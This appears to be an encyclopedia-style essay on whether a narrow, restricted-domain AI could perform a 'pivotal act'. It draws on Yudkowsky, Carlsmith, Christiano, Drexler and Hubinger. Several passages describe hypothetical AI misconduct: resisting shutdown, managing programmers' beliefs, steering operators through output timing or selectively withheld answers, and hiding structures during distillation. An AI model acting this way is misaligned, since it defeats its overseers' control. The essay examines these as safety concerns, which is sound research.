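# Pivotal Acts and Restricted-Domain AI: Can a Narrow System Perform a Decisive Task?

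## What a pivotal act is, and what strategic awareness means

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that settles humanity's long-run prospects for the better, or drastically improves them, when machines are about to outthink people. Writers on the subject usually imagine someone carrying it out with the help of an advanced AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a careful group builds a very capable AI that does what its makers want. A few months later, a less careful group may build one that doesn't, and the first group's success will have achieved very little unless someone has used those months to change the situation permanently.

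An AI strong enough for that job could itself be dangerous. One suggested solution is a restricted-domain AI, which learns a great deal about a single technical field and almost nothing about people, computers or its own position. A reader commenting on a 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an AI that designs microscopic machines might need to know "basically just physics and chemistry", and so need not be an agent, or risky, at all. Whether such a system is possible depends on how decisive the act has to be and what the system must not know.

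### The billion-year test

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's page on a site of explanatory articles, defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. An existential catastrophe makes a large negative one. The long time span excludes acts whose effects would fade over history. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market qualifies. The page grants that a cure for cancer would be good for people, but it would not change the danger from AI.

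"Pivotal" had a broader meaning in older texts. It covered catastrophes as well as rescues, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. Researchers then found that they had no precise term for the rescues alone, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for those. Wrecking the world is presumably far easier than securing it, so a question like "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" has quite different answers under the two meanings.

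Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and wants them not to. His example is a researcher who has a grant for AI safety and would like to write a manageable paper about self-driving trucks and unemployment. The researcher can always argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but a huge number of other causes also affect the outcome, and the paper's contribution is tiny by comparison.

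A harder case is an AI that can only output proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems its operators chose beforehand. A machine checks each proof and then discards it. This is about as safe as a powerful AI could get, and it would advance mathematics, which helps with alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Yudkowsky still doesn't count it as pivotal, because nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. If someone did, MIRI would make the device a research priority. He said much the same about theorem-proving AI in general in the conversation with Ngo, adding that he wouldn't know how to build one without killing everybody.

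An AI could perform a pivotal act by scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about twenty-seven years to think per calendar day. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the scan alone would not save anyone. It counts as pivotal because no other such researchers would exist and everyone's best strategy would change after the scan.

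The page also compares the future to a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends the game. Companies may well want voice assistants more than general AI, but a voice assistant is a low card, and dealing continues after it. A card that slows the deal by 1% changes nothing important. A card that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is, in Yudkowsky's words, "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

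The page doesn't specify where between one and eighty percentage points an act becomes pivotal. It lists borderline cases, including a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. Enough one-point changes would also add up to a large shift, which is partly why some critics reject the concept altogether.

### The looser sense

Many people use the term for anything that stops or delays rival AI projects. AISafety.info's entry *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes the typical use as a unilateral action with powerful AI, usually one that holds back AI progress or keeps others from building dangerous systems. It adds that in loose usage even a human attack on a single laboratory might qualify, although Yudkowsky meant acts that involve powerful AI. (His own list is not quite so strict: it includes a drastic enhancement of human intelligence, with no AI attached.)

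The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the Arbital page to 2015 and criticizes people for now applying the term to mere delays of a few years or decades. One reply sensibly proposes that a delay counts as pivotal if there is a way to use the time to secure a lasting good outcome. For example, if a second plan will succeed provided humanity survives another six years, then an act that provides those six years is enough. Otherwise, the delay has to last as long as the remaining work.

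Some of the looseness in the term goes back to Yudkowsky himself, who told Ngo that somebody must prevent the world's destruction within a window of three months to two years after the first general AI. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* similarly describes a pivotal act as using one's own AI to keep other AIs from destroying the world. The choice of sense matters for restricted-domain AI because it's much easier to imagine a narrow tool that sets competitors back a year than one that has a decisive effect. An argument that starts with the second kind of tool and switches to the first without acknowledgment shows little.

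### The question for limited AI

Yudkowsky uses the definition to ask a design question: for which pivotal act would an AI that can do it, but can't do certain other things, be much safer to build? Safety alone is easy to achieve, since Google Maps is safe, as is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can perform a pivotal act. A *weak* pivotal act would be one that an AI too limited to be dangerous could perform.

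He gives two reasons to expect trouble. Most interesting tasks require general cognitive ability, and most interesting goals are hard to specify safely because they involve so much of what people value. A restricted-domain AI mainly addresses the second problem, by pursuing a technical goal that involves few human values. The first problem remains, and designers hope that general ability can be separated into parts, some of which the task does not need. They would most like to leave out strategic awareness.

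### Two definitions of strategic awareness

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes "big-picture strategic awareness" as a model of the world that includes certain general facts: that the system runs on computing hardware, that it stops running if someone switches the hardware off, and that an Internet exists and leads to more hardware. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* explains that an AI that can represent the consequences of shutdown has a reason to look for ways to prevent it, even without a survival instinct, because the AI would do worse at almost any goal once it was off. If it can also represent its programmers as agents with beliefs, it has a reason to manage what they believe.

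Besides knowledge, this behaviour requires an ability Yudkowsky calls cross-domain consequentialism, which means working backwards from a goal through steps in different fields, such as memory chips, then radio signals, then computer networks. He also suggests that a rough grasp of the big picture might come well before detailed competence in those fields, so an AI that knows nothing about network security could still know enough to want to stay switched on.

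Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built planning into the definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) starts from agentic planning, which means making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does this, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't either, unless it chooses its words to bring about some outcome.

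An agentic planner has strategic awareness, for Carlsmith, if the models it plans with represent reasonably well what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. He offers two test questions:

- What would happen if I had access to more computing power?
- What would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off?

The system should be able to answer these questions about as well as a human could, and it must use the same models when it plans. AlphaGo searches many moves ahead, but it lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the game of Go and don't include the possibility of being switched off. Carlsmith treats strategic awareness as a matter of degree. He doesn't require that a system literally contain a planning module, only that it behave enough like a planner that we can predict its behavior by treating it as one.

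A language model that answers both questions fluently but does nothing with the answers has strategic awareness by Yudkowsky's definition but not by Carlsmith's. A system can therefore fall short of Carlsmith's stricter definition either because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't plan with it. Restricted-domain AI relies on the system lacking the knowledge. Where that is possible, it seems the more reliable approach, since a model that already has the knowledge may start to plan with it as soon as someone runs it as an agent.

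### Situational awareness is something else

Strategic awareness is often confused with situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers tell a model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't, and a situationally aware model answers in German. A model can pass this test without any idea of what more computing power would do for it. The two kinds of awareness overlap, because both of Carlsmith's questions contain the word "I", and a system with no representation of itself could hardly apply the answers to itself.

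Current usage doesn't clearly distinguish strategic awareness from situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sorts situational awareness into five levels, from recognising oneself as an AI up to modelling one's own behaviour. The fourth level, "strategic awareness", is reasoning about what one's outputs will mean for one's future existence, modification or deployment. This is narrower than Carlsmith's notion, which includes power over the world at large. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, defines situational awareness broadly enough to include causal inference and planning. A program like AlphaGo, if adapted to take the test, might earn credit for planning without any notion that it was a program.

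Situational awareness is also hard to measure. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that leading language models have robust self-recognition and an emerging ability to tell testing from real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. A model that recognises a public test may have memorised it, and a model that describes its own habits may be repeating a learned template. The review gives weight to experiments by Phuong and colleagues in which models failed situational awareness tasks. But a model may also fail because the test is bad, which makes it hard to certify that a restricted system lacks the relevant awareness.

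### Narrow in performance, narrow in learning

"Narrow AI" is similarly ambiguous. Carlsmith remarks that the usual contrast between narrow and general AI conflates a system's ability to perform tasks with its ability to learn them. Ben Goertzel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), quoted in *agi (disambiguation)*, requires a system both to solve varied problems and to learn to solve new ones that it had no information about when it was built.

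Yudkowsky illustrates narrowness with animals. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and come up with a dam reinforced by honeycomb, because they are narrow in what they can learn. A person who has studied only chemistry is narrow in a much shallower way, since they could learn other subjects by reading about them.

A restricted-domain AI would probably resemble the chemist. Hard technical problems seem to require a powerful learning method, and powerful methods tend to work across many subjects. Arbital's *Limited AGI* notes that a general AI has no separate hand-made modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its makers cannot simply give it different levels of ability with each. The system's narrowness would then come from its data and its history. If it kept learning after training, or came across informative material while working,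 it could fill the gaps in its knowledge. Yudkowsky lists three ways an AI could acquire the big picture. Its programmers could teach it the facts, but it could also be general enough to learn them unaided, or good enough at improving itself to become that general.

Builders can limit what a system is allowed to do as well as what it knows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests doing both for narrow agents. Builders would train the agent on limited data or distill it from a generalist (train a small model to imitate a larger one), and would allow it only actions within its specialty, such as running a drug-discovery robot. The paper holds that this could make the risk acceptably small in some cases, though not zero.

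### Stating the proposal exactly

With these terms in hand the proposal comes down to a claim about sets of abilities. Let P be the collection of ability sets that suffice for some pivotal act, and let D be the collection of those that bring strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. A member of P or D is a whole bundle of abilities, not a single skill. Google Maps has a bundle that belongs to neither collection, and a general superintelligence has one that belongs to both. The proposal needs a bundle S such that

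- S is in P,
- S is not in D, and
- training can produce a system that has S without picking up, along the way, the further abilities that would put it in D.

Adding abilities to a bundle doesn't take it out of P, so the aim is to find small bundles that are still in P. The more the people working with the AI can check, build or decide for themselves, the fewer abilities the AI needs.

The definitions allow such a bundle. *Advanced agent properties* says that an AI good enough at protein design and engineering to reach molecular nanotechnology would have potentially pivotal abilities, however capable it was in other domains. The brain-scanning AI in the Arbital example is a less certain candidate than it looks, because Yudkowsky stipulates that it cannot model human minds in detail, and that restriction alone wouldn't stop it from knowing that it runs on a computer with an off switch.

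*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) plots existing systems by capability and by "Property X", which includes agency, planning and strategic awareness. On Property X, it rates AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, none to low; CICERO, which plays Diplomacy, medium; and Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many different tasks, high. These ratings are subjective, and they credit Gato with strategic awareness "within each domain of application". This differs from Carlsmith's standard, because a system could plan well in every game it plays without having any model of power outside those games. Matteucci and colleagues expect systems low in Property X to deliver most of the benefits of advanced AI, including in drug and materials discovery. But they expect the restriction to be a disadvantage in autonomous scientific discovery, which is close to the work that a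 restricted-domain AI would have to do.

Staying outside D removes only one danger, since a system with no notion of power can still produce a design that fails disastrously or that its owners misuse. The claim can also fail in two ways. Every bundle in P may already lie in D because the technical work itself requires planning about the wider world, or a suitable bundle may exist that no practical training method leads to. One bundle that met all three conditions would be enough to vindicate the proposal, while a sceptic has to argue against every bundle in P, including those nobody has thought of yet.

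## Which tasks would be decisive and what abilities they demand

A search for a bundle of abilities that lies in P and outside D must start with a task, because the task determines which abilities the AI can do without. People have proposed several tasks, which differ in what the AI must know, what it must produce, who does the rest of the work, and whether the AI must predict people, especially people who would try to stop it.

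### Strawberries and GPUs

Yudkowsky uses a small task to illustrate how capable the AI would have to be. It must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule, and then stop, without causing a disaster. No laboratory can copy a strawberry like this, so an AI that could would be far better than people at biological engineering. The task also tests control, because the AI's makers would have to get the AI to pursue only this goal and stop when it was done. Copying a strawberry wouldn't be a pivotal act, since it wouldn't decide how the next billion years go, but it would require the ability that a pivotal act needs.

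Yudkowsky's better-known yardstick is destroying all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he offers this as a stand-in for a decisive act and says he doesn't advocate it. The machines that destroyed the GPUs would have to operate all over an open, complicated world, which would make the AI "needlessly difficult to align". He calls the task a mild overestimate of the power a decisive act requires. Otherwise, he adds, it would be the smallest act that works, and he couldn't deny proposing it.

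In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had a different act in mind, one that would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable. He didn't name it, so nobody else can check which abilities it would require.

Copying a strawberry and destroying GPUs both require superhuman engineering at a tiny scale, but the second task is much broader. An AI can copy strawberries at a bench, while one that destroys GPUs has to deal with owners who would defend them. It therefore needs a model of its opponents, and it could hardly plan around them without representing itself as something they want to stop. That puts it squarely in D. Yudkowsky often asks how an alignment proposal would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. This is a good way to check whether a proposal addresses systems that are powerful enough. It is a much weaker guide to how many kinds of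 knowledge the AI needs, since he says an act with fewer complications would do.

### Checked proofs

The theorem-proving oracle needs less knowledge of the world than any other candidate. Yudkowsky argues for it in a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could do harm. When she proposes putting the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, he replies that it might manipulate the radio signal or the person reading the answers. She cuts the answers to a few bits, and he points out that their timing also carries information, and that an AI choosing between two policies could steer the future with a single bit. They end up with the proofs-only AI described earlier and a checker that reports only whether each proof is valid.

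Bob agrees that the theorem-proving box might be safe, but asks what it's for. He says researchers at MIRI spend most of their effort working out which theorem they want, and proving it seldom holds them up. If they had always had the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. An oracle that also suggested theorems would help more, but it would have a rich channel for influencing the design of later AIs, which is the danger Alice was trying to remove.

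The oracle needs to know only mathematics and doesn't have to model people or opponents. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a superhuman prover might well be possible without agency. Some outer program would have to direct the search for a proof, as in AlphaZero, but that program wouldn't need to reason about itself.

A recent case supports Arbital's view that proofs alone aren't pivotal, at least so far. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof to be correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it might help the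 field after "some serious re-writing". Mathematicians had more to work with here than Yudkowsky's design would give them, because OpenAI published its proof, whereas the oracle's operators would throw theirs away. Two weeks is a short time to judge by, but even a perfect understanding of fluids would not reduce the danger from AI.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes using the oracle to produce whole designs, which would be more useful than theorems, without giving the AI any choice about their content. Suppose engineers can write a formal specification, and a computer can quickly check whether a design meets it. They first ask whether any valid design is shorter than a given number of bits, and vary the number until they know the length of the shortest. Then they ask whether a valid design of that length begins with 0. If so, they write down 0, and if not, 1. They then ask whether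 a valid design begins with the bits found so far followed by another 0, and continue until the design is complete, so a design a million bits long takes about a million questions. The result is the shortest valid design, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short.

A "no" from the AI is harder to check than a "yes", which it can prove by producing a design. If the engineers took its word for a "no", it could steer them by lying. The post therefore relies on interactive proofs, in which a weak but honest verifier puts randomized questions to a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The theorem IP = PSPACE guarantees that this method can verify both "yes" and "no" answers to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

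The post then rates finding proofs and designing software to a specification as clearly possible but probably not pivotal. It rates designing nanotechnology as clearly pivotal but leaves open whether anyone could write the specification. It rates finding AI designs that people can understand as uncertain on both counts.

Most of the difficulty now lies in writing the specification. A nanomachine that meets a careless specification could still be a disaster, even though no hostile mind chose it. The AI's one remaining freedom is to withhold answers, and by doing so selectively it could steer its operators towards other questions and so towards a plan of its own. The post describes this as potentially fatal. A prover that knew only mathematics would have no such plan, which is a good reason to combine the box with restricted training.

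*Provably safe systems* (2023) suggests a more direct use for proofs. An AI would have to prove that an action is safe before the surrounding hardware let it act, and reliable checkers that need little computation would verify the proof whether or not the AI was trustworthy. If every powerful AI ran behind such guardrails, the result could well be decisive. But the people writing the rules would need formal models of physical and even social systems. They would also have to get the checkers installed everywhere, including in the laboratories of people who don't want them, and a prover can't help with that.

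### Faster and cleverer researchers

The brain-scanning AI has much more to do. At 10,000 times normal speed, each of the fifty researchers would live through about 833 years in one calendar month, and together they would do nearly 42,000 years of work. Yudkowsky's shortest estimate of the time available is three months, which would give each researcher 2,500 years.

The act might still be pivotal even if the AI fell far short of this. At only 100 times normal speed, each researcher would do 25 years of work in three months, for a total of 1,250 years. The gain is smaller for research that depends on the outside world, because physical experiments would still run at normal speed.

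To design the scanner, the AI would have to know the physics and chemistry of brain tissue, how nerve cells carry signals, and a good deal about instruments, but it wouldn't have to outwit anyone. Yudkowsky stipulates that it must neither model minds in detail nor simulate whole brains as test cases, so people would have to test whether the running copy still thinks like the original, presumably on animals first. They might also write the software that runs the scans, since an AI that wrote it would need to know a lot about computers, which a restricted-domain AI is supposed not to. If people also built the scanner, the AI would only have to design it.

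It is unclear whether an AI could produce that design without running experiments. Yudkowsky treats pure mathematics as the least dangerous kind of research. Science in which the AI plans its own experiments is much more dangerous, because planning an experiment means choosing actions for their effects on the world. He places science on data the AI had no part in collecting, such as particle collider records, between the two. He told Ngo that he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this middle kind. The scanner might come close if human scientists chose and ran all the experiments, though they would probably need many rounds, and the AI would have to specify what information it needed from each.

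Enhancing human intelligence is a slower way to reach the same goal. The AI would need to know genetics and neurobiology to produce a drug, an implant or a set of genetic changes for doctors to use. It wouldn't need a model of opponents, and it could treat the brain as an organ. Time is the main obstacle. A child conceived today needs more than twenty years to become a researcher, while Yudkowsky allows at most two years after the first general AI. A treatment for adults would work sooner, but it would have to improve an already developed brain, and doctors would want to test it for years. Enhancement therefore looks pivotal only if it begins long before general AI arrives, or if something else delays general AI for a generation.

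A reader of the 2021 conversation proposed withholding enough facts about the physical world and human biology that a narrow AI couldn't model the world well enough to take over, and using only answers that people can verify. This suits the proof oracle very well, but it suits the scanner and the enhancement drug poorly because they involve human biology. For those tasks, the developers would have to give the AI information about nerve cells while withholding information about what people believe and want.

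### Monitoring the world

In 2012 Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", which would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better. It would be a general intelligence, somewhat smarter than a person, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a large force of robots. Such a system would be decisive, but it would have every ability that a restricted-domain AI should lack. Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk, objected that the nanny would be hard to control and proposed assembling one from narrow AI. In his version, narrow systems search surveillance data for signs of dangerous projects, and a human authority acts on what they find.

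The AI in Turchin's version has to know a lot about people, at least about how they behave when they are building something they want to hide. Yet it may lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. A program that flags suspicious purchases of chips makes predictions, and it doesn't choose actions by working out what they would lead to. Its opponents would learn to evade it, but human analysts could keep retraining it, as banks do with programs that detect fraud. So an AI can model people extensively and still be outside D. (Turchin also considers using narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over rivals, which would be much harder to do without planning against them.)

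Whether this kind of monitoring is pivotal depends on the authority that acts on the warnings. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using an AI that answers formal questions to earn more than $100 billion, spending the money on an international agency that looks for dangerous AI research, and building support for a ban. The post puts the annual budgets of the American NSA and CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would fund an agency the size of both combined for four years. The author admits to having thought much less about the last step, stopping the research. One commenter replied that these were two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it, and that a very rich donor could pay for the second without any AI. That seems right, because the AI contributes money and information, which a government could get in other ways, but not the power to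 enforce a ban.

### Alignment research

Ngo suggested an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. He expected AI systems to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrow tasks like this research, before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. He thought the research depends less than seeking power does on having large ambitions and being able to pursue them for years. He admitted that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific.

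Yudkowsky considered using an AI to solve alignment one of the most dangerous candidates. Such an AI would have to write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail", and he would much rather use an AI that engineered nanosystems. Its output would also be harder to check than a proof, which a program can verify, because people would have to read the theory of alignment, understand it and decide whether to rely on it. An AI that meant harm could include a flaw in the theory that readers would miss.

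A simpler objection to using a restricted-domain AI for alignment research is that it would have to know about AI systems that resist shutdown, deceive their makers and gain power. Its makers would then have to rely on it not to use that knowledge in its plans. They could instead give it only mathematical subproblems with the context removed. This would be safer, but the AI, like the proof oracle, would then be helping with the part of the work that takes MIRI the least time.

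### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

*AGI Ruin* denies that any weak pivotal act exists, if it has to be something that people can't do today and that would keep any other AI from destroying the world a year later. "There are no pivotal weak acts", Yudkowsky writes. He mentions that people have looked for one and failed, but he also has an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. If people could do the act without AI, they could do it now. They can't, because others of about the same ability oppose them.
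2. The AI must therefore work out something that people were nowhere near working out for themselves.
3. Keeping everyone else from building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of power over the world.
4. An AI that can exercise so much power isn't safe through weakness.

The failed search is weak evidence by itself because few people have taken part. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* gives a plausible reason why. Finding a decisive use for a mathematical AI requires deep knowledge of both the mathematics and the field of application, and until recently there was nothing to gain from trying because no such AI existed. Yudkowsky doesn't rely much on the search either. He thinks nobody has found a weak pivotal act because there was never any reason to expect one.

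His argument is better, and it rules out several candidates. The plain proof oracle is weak and changes nothing. Monitoring fails because it lacks enforcement, and if a government had the will and the means to enforce a ban, people could start monitoring now.

The argument has much less force against the brain scanner. The people who would like to build one aren't held back by an opponent who outwits them. They lack knowledge of tissue and instruments, which the AI could supply while knowing little else. The power to change the world would then belong to the fifty researchers and whoever runs the computers. The argument does show that the AI would have to be very strong at something, but not that it would need strategic awareness, because ignorance can keep even a strong AI harmless.

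Yudkowsky answers that abilities don't stay separate. He says nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because the same methods work for both. If designing a brain scanner and manipulating people are that similar, a system that can do the first won't stay ignorant of the second. But this is a claim about how AI systems learn, and it doesn't follow from the claim that no weak pivotal act exists.

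His own hopes involve a good deal of restriction. He told Ngo that the first workable solution to alignment, if one ever comes, would probably be "98%" a matter of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that it doesn't need to think about. But he doesn't believe the other 2% will come without deliberate work. *AGI Ruin* compares an AI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the features that keep it safe. He says he would accept an AI that carried out the engineering with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

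Yudkowsky also argues that developers can let an AI fail a million times at a game but not at nanotechnology, so the AI would have to apply what it learned in cheap, safe training to something very different. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, disagrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects early AI systems to achieve impressive engineering by training on small tasks with quick feedback and then contributing to large projects, with many people involved at first. Building a brain scanner divides quite well into optics, chemistry and tracing nerve fibres, but destroying GPUs is harder to practise in parts because, as Yudkowsky notes, people would notice the failed attempts.

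Christiano also questions the assumption that the AI will act on a world much like today's. He argues that before anyone has an AI that can build nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems will have advanced research or made the danger obvious. They could also have used up the easy opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. In that case the last step needs less power, and perhaps no single step is pivotal. This is a serious objection to step 3, but it gives little support to the idea that a single narrow system could perform a decisive task, since it spreads the work over many systems, most of them probably not narrow.

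*AGI Ruin* holds that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. How much this helps depends on the task. Engineers can test a brain scanner on a mouse and reject the scanner if the copied brain behaves wrongly. But a theory of how to control a superintelligence might pass every test that people can safely run and still fail on an actual superintelligence.

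*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight DeepMind safety researchers, who list the claim about weak pivotal acts among those that divided them most. Three of the four comments on it support the claim, each with a condition, such as that the act must be a single move that overturns the situation, or that it must stop every other AGI from coming into existence. The fourth suggests that there may be engineering solutions "that don't involve high general-purpose agency". Two comments support the related claim that narrow AI is insufficient, and three oppose it, one of them because narrow AI could help people cooperate. Much of this disagreement is about how much an act must achieve to count as pivotal. Turchin's monitoring and Christiano's many small contributions would count under a lower standard, but not under Yudkowsky's.

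By his standard, the scanner comes closest to meeting both conditions, provided that people do the building, testing and programming. The extended oracle comes next, if anyone can write the specification.

| Candidate | What the AI must know | What it produces | Who carries it out | Model of people or opponents? | In P? | Outside D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof oracle | Mathematics | "Valid" or "not valid" | Mathematicians | Neither | No known way | Very likely |
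| Oracle that yields designs | Mathematics and a formal specification | A design, one bit at a time | Engineers | Neither | Yes, if someone can specify nanotechnology | Likely, if the prover knows only mathematics |
| Brain scanner | Physics, chemistry, nerve cells, instruments | A design for a device | Engineers, then fifty researchers | Brains as objects; no opponents | Likely | Possible, if people do the testing and programming |
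| Intelligence enhancement | Genetics, neurobiology | A drug, implant or genetic change | Doctors | Brains as organs; no opponents | Only with decades to spare | Possible |
| Destruction of GPUs (stand-in only) | Nanotechnology and the open world | Actions | The AI's machines | Both | Yes | No |
| Goertzel's AI nanny | Nearly everything | Decisions and actions | The AI and its robots | Both | Yes | No |
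| Turchin's narrow monitoring | Signs of hidden AI projects | Warnings | A government or agency | Both, but only to predict | Only with enforcement | Likely |
| Alignment research | AI systems, code, human psychology | Theories and code | AI developers | People, in detail | Likely, if it succeeds | Unlikely |

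## How an AI's training can be restricted to one domain

The AI that designs a brain scanner stays outside D only if it remains ignorant of people, computers and power. Developers could try to keep it ignorant by starting with an empty system and choosing what to teach it. They could also try to build a system that avoids certain topics even when it encounters them, but that looks considerably harder.

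### Drexler's distilled learner

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, worked out a detailed scheme of the first sort for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) assumes that AI systems can already rewrite AI systems to make them smarter, with no clear limit. He also assumes that nobody understands what these systems contain, that companies will use them anyway, and that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. He proposes having such a system write the smallest program that can still learn.

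Minimum description length (MDL), an idea from statistics, ranks explanations of data by how many bits it takes to write down the explanation plus any details of the data it leaves out. A program that computes the first million digits of pi fits on a few lines, so it ranks far above a list of the digits. Drexler applies the idea to AI systems. A system's description length is roughly the number of bits it takes to write the system down, and a shorter system has less room for knowledge it doesn't need.

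He writes the procedure as an operator called Improve. It takes a base AI that does the rewriting, an object AI for it to rewrite, and a metric that scores the result on a set of tasks. Ordinarily the metric rewards intelligence:

`Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI`

If the metric rewards smallness instead, the same operator produces a smaller system that still passes the tasks. For distillation, developers use the initial AI as both base and object:

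`Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI`

The tasks test what the product can do after studying a suitable course, and the product may know almost nothing at the start. If L(p) is the length of a program p and S(p) is its score after the course, the initial AI searches for the smallest L(p) among programs whose S(p) reaches a set threshold. Its time and computing power are limited, so the program it finds may not be the shortest one that reaches the threshold.

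Suppose the initial AI contains a list of 50,000 English words, at about 40 bits each. Deleting the list would shorten the program by two million bits without lowering its score on a test taken after English lessons. Drexler points out that infants have no vocabulary and still learn to talk. A system with no built-in knowledge also couldn't deduce the words, because they don't follow from logic any more than Chinese or Klingon words do. The same is true of most of history and biology, and of chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Detailed plans for the outside world would also be deleted, because they have to contain facts about it. Mathematics, logic, statistics and some computer science would probably remain.

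The distilled system could still be dangerous. The metric requires it to be able to improve AI systems without limit, so it is capable even though it knows little, and its safety depends on what people teach it next.

Developers then make several copies of the learner and give each a general course in how to learn, followed by a course in one field. Drexler uses the term "knowledge metering" for controlling and auditing this material. His examples of specialists include a theorem prover and a designer of hypersonic aircraft that handles structure, heat and airflow together. For work on a brain scanner, the courses would cover optics, chemistry and nerve cells. Afterward, developers can run a second distillation that removes whatever the specialty doesn't need, including the ability to learn, so the specialist couldn't take up a new subject such as politics, as a human chemist could.

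Tasks also carry information. A system that received a hundred requests for scanner parts could infer a good deal about who wants a scanner and what tools they have. Drexler proposes saving a copy of the trained specialist, called a checkpoint, and starting every task from it, so that nothing the system learns from one request carries over to the next. Because this would also erase useful discoveries, he would allow developers to keep finished results, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a catalogue for later copies to consult.

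All of this depends on the initial AI doing the distillation honestly. Drexler assumes that AI systems become able to improve AI systems before they become dangerous agents, or at least that developers can return to a harmless checkpoint and redevelop the ability under control. That way, the developers never have to outwit a hostile AI. He also considers an AI that hides its plans inside structures the task requires, and replies that a distiller would build compact new structures and discard the old ones without having to understand them. But this helps only if the distiller is trustworthy, because a hostile one can hide something in the new structures.

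Drexler pointed out in 2015 that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge, because the code was short and the knowledge came from data. That is still true of a neural network before training. But today's language models owe much of their ability to learn quickly to training on enormous amounts of human writing, so the strongest learner available to the Improve operator would already know a great deal about people. Distillation would have to separate the ability to learn from that knowledge. Drexler argues that it could, but has not demonstrated it.

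He concedes other weak points. Metering controls what a system receives, but the system can also infer things, and he says the extent of this may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when the system is given informal samples of world knowledge. He also leaves open how to measure description length. A practical measure might let the program call ready-made algorithms from a library and count each call as only a few bits. Using anything in the library would then add little to the measured length, so developers would have to check the library as carefully as the curriculum. Joining specialist systems into larger ones, as most real engineering would require, could also bring back the dangers of a general AI.

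### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a simpler procedure that skips the distillation. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, calls it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers train a model only on abstract problems from these fields. They also use transparency tools (methods for finding out what a neural network is computing) to check that the model's computation is limited to these subjects. If this works, they get a model that is good at solving technical problems but has no detailed representation of how people behave, so it is much less able to deceive them.

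Hubinger judges every design in his overview on four criteria, and STEM AI has trouble with most of them. One criterion, outer alignment, is whether we would like a model that pursued its training objective. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test, because the best possible solver of technical problems would have the usual reasons to gather computing power and avoid being switched off.

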